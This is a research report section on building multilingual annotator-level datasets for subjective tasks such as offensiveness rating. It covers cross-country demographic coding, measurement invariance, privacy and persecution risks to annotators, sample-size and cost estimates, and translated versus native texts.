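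A survey can also ask the same question in every country but use different answer options in each. The World Values Survey does this with a single variable for ethnic group. The World Values Survey (2023) file for Iraq uses codes from 368001 to 368004, and the World Values Survey (2024) file for the United States uses 840001 to 840005. The first three digits identify the country, so Iraqi and American groups have different codes. The European Social Survey asks about ancestry instead, and *Developing a Measure of Socio-cultural Origins for the European Social Survey* also gives separate results for country-specific variables.

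Annotators in every country might answer the same core questions about age, gender, education and first language, so that researchers could compare countries. A local module could add questions about caste in India, region of origin in Italy or vote in the last presidential election in Indonesia, for comparing annotators within a country.

Researchers could also give each local answer a broader code, such as "belongs to the country's largest ethnic group" or "belongs to a smaller one". This allows more comparisons, but the code won't mean the same thing everywhere. White South Africans are a minority with high average incomes, unlike most ethnic minorities in Europe.

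The codes should also record why an answer is missing. In the World Values Survey (2024) file for Türkiye, ethnic group is missing for all 2,415 respondents and coded −5. The questionnaire uses a different code, −2, for refusals, so readers can tell that the data are not missing because respondents declined to answer.

### What is measurement invariance?

Even a perfectly translated question may not measure the same thing in two countries. Survey researchers call a set of questions invariant if people with the same underlying attitude tend to give the same answers wherever they live. They usually test this with several questions about one attitude and a simple model of each answer:

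answer = starting point + slope × attitude + random error

There are three common levels of invariance, and each allows more comparisons than the one before.

| Level | What must match between countries | What researchers can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions belong to which attitude | Whether the attitude has the same general structure |
| Metric | The slopes as well | How strongly the attitude is related to something else, such as labels |
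| Scalar | The starting points as well | Countries' average attitudes |

Suppose Brazilians and Japanese people care equally about purity, but Brazilians are readier to agree with any statement a researcher shows them. Brazil's average might then be half a point higher on a five-point scale, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that Brazilians care more about purity. Comparisons within each country could still be sound, because the people who care most would still have the highest scores.

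*D3CODE* grouped annotators by their answers to a morality questionnaire. One group, mostly from South Asia, sub-Saharan Africa and the Arab world, agreed strongly with the statements about all six values. The group that agreed least came mostly from Western Europe, Oceania and East Asia. The grouping alone can't show whether members of the first group hold stronger moral values or are more inclined to agree with statements in general.

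People may also use the labels differently. Although all the comments were in English, annotators in North America, Western Europe and Oceania were more likely than others to choose "I don't understand". Americans probably understand English at least as well as Egyptians do, so part of the difference may be in how willing people are to admit confusion.

Researchers can't apply this test to a single factual question, such as a person's religion. Instead, they can ask a few people in each country what they took the question to mean, and rewrite it if the interpretations differ. Not every project needs invariance between countries. A study of whether devout Indonesians judge insults differently from other Indonesians only needs questions that work in Indonesia.

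### What do privacy law and persecution rule out?

Article 9 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives extra protection to data that reveal a person's ethnic origin, political opinions or religious beliefs, and to data about their health, sex life or sexual orientation. An organisation may not process such data about annotators unless an exception applies. The two most relevant exceptions are the person's explicit consent and scientific research under a law that requires safeguards. Age, gender and education have only the ordinary protection given to all personal data.

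The regulation covers a German university's work even if its annotators live in Kenya. It still applies when names are replaced with numbers, if the university can work out who is who. People must also be able to withdraw their consent as easily as they gave it. Withdrawal is difficult with a public dataset, because its makers can't delete the copies that other people have downloaded.

A question can be legal to ask and still endanger the annotators who answer it. Sex between men is a crime in Kenya and Nigeria, so a file that identifies a gay annotator there could lead to arrest or blackmail. In Indonesia, a 2008 government decree forbids Ahmadis from spreading their beliefs, and a mob killed three Ahmadis in 2011. IndoToxic2024's public records show whether each annotator is Ahmadi or LGBTQ+. The records give ten facts about each of only 19 people, so almost every annotator's description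 must be unique.

*D3CODE* deliberately left out questions about sexual orientation. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), whose annotators all lived in Britain, reports sexual orientation only for the group as a whole: 84% were heterosexual, 9% bisexual and 5% homosexual. Where even asking is dangerous, a researcher could ask about something less revealing, such as whether the person has experienced abuse online. The answer would not show which group the person belongs to, but it might be as useful for explaining their labels.

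### How did GENDIS handle the trade-off?

*GENDIS* used nine annotators, three each in India, Kenya and Nigeria. They decided whether each comment mentioned gender and, if so, whether it did so positively, negatively or neutrally. Every annotator labelled all 3,200 comments from their own country. The researchers found the annotators through professional networks and made the questions about their backgrounds optional, and eight of the nine answered.

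The researchers released every annotator's labels but reported backgrounds only for each country's team, because individuals might otherwise have been identifiable. *Hatemoji*'s three annotators faced the same risk. Each team had only one man, so linking gender alone to the labels would have shown which 3,200 labels were his. In a professional network, the people who recognised him could include future employers.

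The summaries are still useful. The Nigerian team reported knowing English, Hausa and Yoruba, but about 7% of the Nigerian comments contain Igbo. The team disagreed on some Igbo comments, such as *nwanyi oma* ("good woman"). Annotators could use translation tools, but a gap in their knowledge of Igbo may partly explain why the Nigerian team agreed less than the others (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.54 on whether a comment mentioned gender, compared with about 0.80 in India and Kenya). Readers can consider this explanation because the team published its languages, but they can't check whether the older or younger Nigerians caused the disagreement.

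*The ComMA Dataset V0.2* individually describes its annotators, who also selected and analysed the posts. People who do that much of the research may well want public credit, but they have to give up anonymity to get it.

For such small panels, the *GENDIS* team's choice was sensible. Larger projects can use several partial remedies.

Broad categories make it harder to identify an annotator. Suppose a project has 400 annotators and records five religions, six regions, three age groups and three levels of education. That makes 270 possible combinations, or about 1.5 people for each, so many annotators will have a combination that nobody else has. With only two categories for each question, there are 16 combinations, with an average of 25 people in each. But Ahmadis and Catholics might then both be recorded as "religious minority", even if the project was meant to find out how they differ.

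Controlled access keeps the detail about annotators but limits who can see it. The public file would contain the labels and a few broad categories, and researchers could apply to see the rest. Someone would have to judge those applications for years after the project's funding ends. A government could also order the holder to hand over the file, so information that could endanger annotators is completely protected only if it is never recorded.

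Separate consent for each question is worthwhile because it lets annotators give their age but withhold their religion, or allow researchers to see an answer that the public cannot. It still leaves gaps in the data. In Community Alignment, 18% of American annotators declined to give their ethnicity, and people with the most to fear from answering may be the most likely to decline. Researchers also have to respect the annotator's choice. The questions become less optional when researchers fill in the answers from their own knowledge, as the *GENDIS* researchers did for the ninth annotator.

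### Does sorting people by country treat them as all alike?

Critics can object that recording annotators' nationality encourages the ecological fallacy, with researchers calculating what "Indians" find offensive as if they all agreed. *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* similarly warns against assuming that the countries it chose for a region represent the whole region.

But researchers can't measure how much Indians disagree with each other, or compare them with people in other countries, unless they know which annotators are Indian. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, responses varied widely within each of the five countries and in a similar pattern, although the same values differ a great deal between countries in the World Values Survey. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because their survey used everyday, non-political requests to a chatbot. The countries did differ in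 how often people chose the model's ordinary reply, which made up 61% of Americans' selections and 35% of Indians'.

The objection applies more strongly to how people use the results. A company could respond to a small average difference by applying a stricter filter to everyone in India. *D3CODE* cautions that a group's tendency to find more content offensive doesn't necessarily justify different moderation rules for that group.

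## How large would a multilingual dataset have to be, and what should it contain?

A dataset that could compare six groups in each of ten countries would need about 3,660 annotators, if each rated 20 texts. Community Alignment had almost as many annotators in five countries, so a collection of this size is realistic. Paying 3,660 annotators would cost around $20,000. Deciding which texts they should rate is harder, because researchers would use translated texts and texts written in the local language to answer different questions.

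### How many annotators would it need?

Suppose researchers want to know whether younger and older Brazilian women differ in how offensive they find a set of comments, on a scale from 1 to 5. They want an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 points if there is one, and only a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none. They also assume that the ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2 points. The usual formula for comparing two averages then gives:

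ratings per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 1.2² / 0.3² ≈ 251

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%.

This formula assumes that the ratings are independent, as they would be if 251 women each rated one comment. But someone who is strict about one comment tends to be strict about the next, so 20 ratings from one person tell researchers less than one rating from each of 20 people. The design effect is the factor by which the number of ratings has to grow to make up for this. If two ratings by the same person have a correlation of 0.2:

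design effect = 1 + (20 − 1) × 0.2 = 4.8

Each group therefore needs about 1,205 ratings (251 × 4.8), or 61 people. Two genders and three age groups make six groups per country, so ten countries need 60 groups of 61 people. Together they would give 73,200 ratings.

Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, found a similar penalty when comparing two models instead of two groups of people. In Kumar and colleagues' toxicity data, the same people rated all 20 comments in a batch. Accounting for this raised the number of ratings needed to tell the models apart two- to fivefold, depending on the measure.

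The standard deviation and the correlation are rough assumptions. In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), people's ratings of the same photograph on a five-point scale had a standard deviation of about 1.0, but comments may divide people more than photographs of streets do. For the correlation, *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) reports that the annotator's identity accounted for 22% to 29% of the variation in ratings, depending on the calculation, though the study had only three annotators. In the POPQUORN analysis by Maurer and colleagues, the standard error quadrupled when they accounted for individual annotators, which implies a design effect of about 16. With around 50 ratings per person, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3.

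The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | People per group | People in total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61 | 3,660 |
| Detect a difference of 0.2 points | 136 | 8,160 |
| Detect a difference of 0.5 points | 22 | 1,320 |
| Standard deviation of 1.0 | 42 | 2,520 |
| Correlation of 0.1 | 37 | 2,220 |
| Correlation of 0.3 | 85 | 5,100 |

The most important choice is the smallest difference worth detecting, which researchers have to judge for themselves. Detecting smaller differences requires larger groups. With 3,660 people, researchers could detect a difference of about 0.17 points between men and women in one country, and about 0.12 points between two countries.

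Comparing every pair of six groups takes 15 comparisons in each country, or 150 in ten countries. If none of the groups really differed, about seven of those comparisons would still look significant. Researchers can avoid this by choosing a few comparisons in advance. They can also use a stricter threshold for the 15 comparisons in a country, but that would raise the number of people needed to about 110 per group.

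Some records will also be unusable. Maurer and colleagues kept 10,958 of the 17,280 people in Kumar and colleagues' dataset after dropping those with missing or contradictory background answers or too few labels. If a new collection lost the same share, it would need about 5,770 recruits to end up with 3,660 people.

### How do existing datasets compare?

The averages below assume that each dataset's annotators were evenly spread across countries and across the same six groups.

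| Dataset | Annotators per country or language | Average per group |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 366 | 61 |
| Community Alignment | 720 | 120 |
| EXIST (Spanish) | 390 | 65 |
| CREHate | 212 | 35 |
| D3CODE | 205 | 34 |
| MultiPICo (other than English) | 54 | 9 |
| IndoToxic2024 | 19 | 3 |

EXIST already reaches the target in Spanish. Its labels are yes or no, so a 0.3-point difference corresponds to about 12 or 13 percentage points. D3CODE's annotators gave about 32 usable labels each, enough to detect a difference of about 0.16 points between two countries, but a difference between two age and gender groups within a country would have to be about 0.39 points to be detected. Community Alignment has plenty of people, but much of its material differs from one annotator to the next.

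### What would it cost?

If a text takes 30 seconds to rate, and the instructions and background questions take ten minutes, each person would work for 20 minutes and the whole collection would take 1,220 hours. Prolific recommends paying at least $12 an hour and charges universities a fee of one third on top, according to its *What is your pricing?*

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Pay for 1,220 hours at $12 | $14,640 |
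| Platform fee | $4,880 |
| Total | $19,520 |

That is about $1,950 per country. The estimate is only a guide, because Prolific doesn't serve many of the countries with the least data. At the $28 to $90 an hour paid for Community Alignment, the annotators' pay alone would be about $34,000 to $110,000.

The estimate also leaves out the researchers' time, which could easily cost more than the annotators. Kunilovskaya and colleagues estimated the cost of having researchers code 41 papers by hand at about €6,300. A multilingual collection needs people in every country to adapt the questions, find texts, check translations and answer annotators' queries.

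### Should the texts be translated or native?

Annotators everywhere can rate the same texts in translation, rate texts written in their own language, or do some of each.

| Texts | Possible causes of a difference between countries | Comparing groups within a country |
|---|---|---|
| The same texts, translated | Annotators' views, language, translation errors | Possible, but the texts may be foreign to everyone |
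| Native texts | Annotators' views, language, choice of texts | Possible, with realistic texts |
| A shared set and a native set | As for translated texts, on the shared set | Possible, with both kinds of text |

Translation is the usual way to build a multilingual dataset. In *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*, Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues (2026) audited 242 datasets used to test language models in several languages. Counting each language in a dataset separately, they found that 56% of the material was translated from English, 36% was native and 8% was partly adapted. The datasets that covered the most languages relied most on translation.

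Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher (2024) built the best example of the translated design, *Multi3Hate*, from 300 memes with English captions. They translated the captions into German, Spanish, Hindi and Mandarin with Google Translate, and two native speakers of each language checked and corrected the results. Then 445 people from the United States, Germany, Mexico, India and China judged whether the memes were hate speech, each in their own language.

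In Multi3Hate, the majority labels of two countries matched on 74% of memes on average, compared with 79% for random panels drawn from all five countries. That five-point gap is larger than the two-point gap in CREHate, where everyone read English. The countries in Multi3Hate may differ more from each other, but the different languages could also have widened the gap.

To find out, Bui and colleagues asked seven bilingual people with ties to both India and the United States to explain why those two countries disagreed. Language errors accounted for only 5.2% of the disagreement and ambiguity for 10.3%. The researchers considered the remaining 84.6% cultural. The low share of language errors is encouraging for translated texts, but the team had removed captions that relied on wordplay, which are the hardest to translate. The explanations are also seven people's opinions about what other annotators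 were thinking.

Translation can change labels even when culture should hardly matter. In *Collective Human Opinions in Semantic Textual Similarity* (2023), people rated how close two sentences were in meaning. Native Chinese speakers reading Chinese gave a noticeably different spread of ratings from native English speakers reading the parallel English pairs. Among Chinese speakers who read the English pairs, professional translators rated them much as native English speakers did, while ordinary bilinguals were closer to the Chinese speakers reading Chinese. Each of these two groups had only five people, but the result suggests that differences in language skill can look like cultural differences.

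Translation can also change the tone of a text. *Contextual effects of sentiment deployment in human and machine translation* (2025) found that translations can drift towards the amount of positive and negative language that is normal in the target language. Human translators preserved the original sentiment better than machines did, and common measures of similarity between a text and its translation did not detect the change. In *NollySenti* (2023), a study of Nigerian film reviews, however, annotators checked over 100 machine-translated sentences and found that the sentiment was usually preserved, sometimes even when the translation was wrong. Film reviews usually make their verdict obvious, so this result may not hold for insults, which can depend on a single word.

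Some translation errors are easy to fix. *Language, Culture, and Ideology* (2025) machine-translated 300 American political tweets into Polish and Russian and found errors in about 7% of the translations, mostly sentences left in English. Manual correction reduced the error rate to 1%. Checks like this catch broken translations, but not correct ones that sound ruder than the original.

Native texts avoid these problems and cover subjects that people in a country argue about. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) cites MultiLoKo, a set of factual questions in 31 languages, where some models' accuracy differed by more than 20 points between locally written and translated questions. Factual questions aren't subjective tasks, but a model that lacks local knowledge will probably struggle with local insults too. However, researchers can't compare countries directly when they use native texts, as with EXIST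 and MultiPICo.

The best option is to combine a shared set of texts with a native set. If each annotator rates ten texts of each kind instead of 20 shared ones, the smallest detectable difference on the shared texts rises from about 0.12 to 0.13 points between two countries, and from 0.30 to 0.32 between two groups within a country. The loss of precision is small because much of the uncertainty comes from the limited number of annotators.

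The shared set should include texts from outside the United States. Researchers could take the same number of texts from each country and translate them into all the other languages, as *From Native Memes to Global Moderation* (2026) did with meme captions to test language models. They could then check whether people react differently to texts from their own country.

Bilingual annotators can help separate the effect of language from the effect of country. Suppose Indians reading Hindi rate a set of comments 0.4 points lower than Americans reading English. Researchers could randomly assign bilingual Indians to read the comments in Hindi or English. If the Hindi readers' ratings were 0.3 points lower, most of the original gap would probably come from the language or the translation. If the two groups gave the same ratings, differences between Indian and American annotators would be a more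 likely explanation. The test would be imperfect because Indians who read English well may not be typical.

### More people per text, or more texts?

The calculation above is for average ratings over many texts. Researchers who want to find which comments two groups rate differently need many ratings of each comment. To detect a one-point gap on a single comment, they would need 23 people from each group.

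This limits the number of texts. If each person rated ten shared and ten native texts, each country would supply 3,660 ratings of each kind. With 23 ratings per text from each country, the shared set could contain about 160 texts, or 16 from each country. If 23 women and 23 men rated each native text, each country could have about 80 native texts. The dataset would be large enough to compare people and test models, but too small to train a good filter by itself.

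Studies disagree about whether to collect more ratings per text or to rate more texts, mainly because they have different goals. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, simulated comparisons between two models and found that even five to ten ratings per text were too few for many common measures. With a fixed total number of ratings, using fewer texts with up to 100 ratings each could give more reproducible results. But *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that researchers could rank systems more consistently by collecting one rating per document than by collecting two ratings per document for half as many documents.

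Pandita and colleagues help reconcile these results. They simulated a perfect imitation of D3CODE's annotators and a worse one with 30% of its answers changed at random, then looked for the smallest number of ratings needed to tell them apart. This took 1,000 ratings, at 100 per text, with a measure that compares the full spread of ratings, and 10,000 with one that checks only whether the most common label matches. The simulation didn't track individuals across texts, so the real numbers are probably higher. Still, researchers who want to know whether a model reproduces disagreement should favour many people per text, while those who only want an overall ranking can favour more texts.

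### How many texts should each person label?

Asking each person to label more texts soon stops being useful for comparing groups. The table uses the same assumptions otherwise and includes ten minutes per person for instructions and background questions.

| Texts per person | People per group | Ratings in total | Paid hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 71 | 42,600 | 1,065 |
| 20 | 61 | 73,200 | 1,220 |
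| 50 | 55 | 165,000 | 1,925 |
| 100 | 53 | 318,000 | 3,180 |

A group needs at least 51 people, however many texts each person labels, because extra ratings from the same people can't show whether they are typical of their group.

But researchers need more than a handful of labels from each person to learn how that person judges texts, and what a model learns this way doesn't help it predict the judgments of annotators it hasn't seen. Orlikowski and colleagues cite a study by Deng and colleagues in which models that had learned about individual annotators did no better on new people than a model that used only the text.

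A few well-chosen examples from each person can be enough to predict their judgements. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) describes work by Kanclerz and colleagues in which a model given a few of a person's labels on highly controversial texts predicted significantly better than a general model. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) used Reddit users' comments to predict their verdicts on other people's behaviour. Five comments similar to the case being judged worked better than statements about the user's demographics or everything the user had written.

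Researchers also need labels they can hold back for testing. If someone labels 20 texts and a model learns from 15, only five remain to check its predictions, and one lucky guess changes the score by 20 percentage points. Most people could label 20 texts, while 30 people in each country label 100. The extra labels would take about 200 paid hours, which would cost about $3,200 at Prolific's recommended rate. For each person who labels 100 texts, half of the labels could describe that person to the model and the other half could test its predictions.

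### What should the makers publish?

For the details of recruitment, Prabhakaran and colleagues suggested a datasheet or a data statement. A data statement, proposed by Emily Bender and Batya Friedman in 2018, describes why the makers chose the texts, which variety of the language they contain, and who wrote and annotated them. Users of a multilingual dataset also need this information attached to the individual labels. A single record might look like this:

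| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Text | Number 93, shared set, written in Portuguese in Brazil |
| Version rated | Hindi, machine translation corrected by two people |
| Annotator | Number 417 |
| Label | 4 out of 5 for offensiveness |
| Background | Woman, 35–54, lives in India, first language Hindi |
| Missing answers | Religion: declined to answer |

Dataset makers can easily forget to record which version of an item each annotator rated, but without that record nobody can check whether a poor translation produced an odd label. They may also have to withhold some background details to protect annotators, and they should state which ones.

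The 2026 audits found that other details are also often missing. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that authors shared their guidelines for only 34.1% of annotation tasks and described the annotators' training for 18.7%. They recommend reporting recruitment, pay, training, language proficiency and quality checks for every task, and adding age, gender, country and politics when the task is subjective. Uppadhyay and colleagues found that only 8 of 51 multilingual test collections reported annotators' demographics, and 17 disclosed pay. The makers of a multilingual dataset should publish the guidelines in every language they used, because the word chosen for "offensive" may be stronger in one language than in another.

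Nwatu and colleagues recommend that a dataset's makers state which countries or populations it represents and how they know. The makers should also list their own institutions' countries separately, so that readers don't mistake a dataset about Kenya for one made in Kenya.

Translated datasets should include a record of what the translators changed. *Social Bias in Multilingual Language Models* (2025) found that 58% of the non-English datasets it reviewed contained adapted material, but most of the work didn't explain the cultural choices behind the adaptations. If translators replace an American politician with a local one, for example, users need to know because the two versions no longer mean the same thing.

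### Who should choose the tasks and definitions?

People from the countries concerned should help choose the tasks and definitions, not just translate them, as Uppadhyay and colleagues recommend. They cite *Samiksha*, a community-centred test of healthcare chatbots, as one of the few projects that incorporate the views of the people concerned. In most of the datasets they audited, researchers had created the material themselves.

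Local knowledge shaped the labelled dataset IndoToxic2024, from the choice of annotators to the questions about their backgrounds. A foreign team that translated an American questionnaire would probably have asked about Black and white people instead of Chinese Indonesians and Ahmadis. The project's weakness was its small size, and outside partners could help by contributing money without taking over the choice of questions.

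Local control makes countries harder to compare. Bui and colleagues gave all their annotators the United Nations' definition of hate speech in their own language, so everyone applied the same rule. But a team in India might want a definition that explicitly covers caste, and one in Kenya might care more about incitement before elections. For each text, annotators could answer one simple question that is the same everywhere, such as how offensive they personally find it, and another that the local team defines. Researchers would use only the shared question to compare countries.

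Local researchers should also get credit. Nwatu and colleagues built the hand-checked part of their atlas with contributors who chose countries they knew, and gave co-authorship to those who completed an agreed amount of work. But a local team doesn't speak for everyone in its country. Researchers at a university in the capital may know little about a rural minority, so the team should publish how it chose the definitions and whom it consulted.

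### What should come first on a small budget?

The answer depends on whether the main aim is to test simulations or to serve more speakers.

The most useful tasks for testing simulations are those where people's backgrounds make a real difference to their labels. Persona prompting works best on such tasks, so Hu and Collier suggested running a regression on some human data before paying for a large simulation. A project could start with a pilot on several tasks and expand the ones where background matters most. The choice of subjects matters too. In Multi3Hate, labels from different countries matched on 78% of the memes about religion but only 61% of those about LGBTQ+ issues, although the LGBTQ+ memes all concerned a single topic.

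The project should keep one task on which groups hardly differ. Models sometimes exaggerate the differences between groups, as Occhipinti and colleagues found with women's ratings of offensiveness, and researchers can catch this only with such a task.

The first languages for this aim should be ones that models already handle well, so that a failure is more likely to reflect a poor simulation than poor grammar. Languages spoken in several countries are especially useful. Spanish in Mexico and Spain and Portuguese in Brazil and Portugal would allow two comparisons between countries without translation. Annotators would cost about $1,950 per country, or about $7,800 for all four. Offensiveness is a sensible first task because D3CODE already has ratings of it from many countries. Politeness or emotion could follow, since annotator-level records for those tasks are mostly in English.

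To serve more speakers, the dataset should start with languages that have many speakers and few or no records, such as Bengali, Hausa and Swahili. The most urgent task is probably judging harmful content. Uppadhyay and colleagues found only about 25 cases in which a dataset tested safety or toxicity in a particular language, almost all in languages that already had plenty of data. Translation and sentiment made up more than half of the tests for the languages with the least data, while safety made up about 1%. Local teams might prefer another task, such as health advice, and they are better placed to know what people there need.

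A project with this aim could also study fewer groups in each place. Comparing only women and men takes 122 people per language, so the 3,660 annotators needed to cover six groups in ten countries could instead cover two groups in 30 languages. The annotators' pay would be about the same, but the project would need guidelines, native texts and a local team for each of the 30 languages. The difficulty of finding those teams would probably limit the project before the cost of the ratings did.
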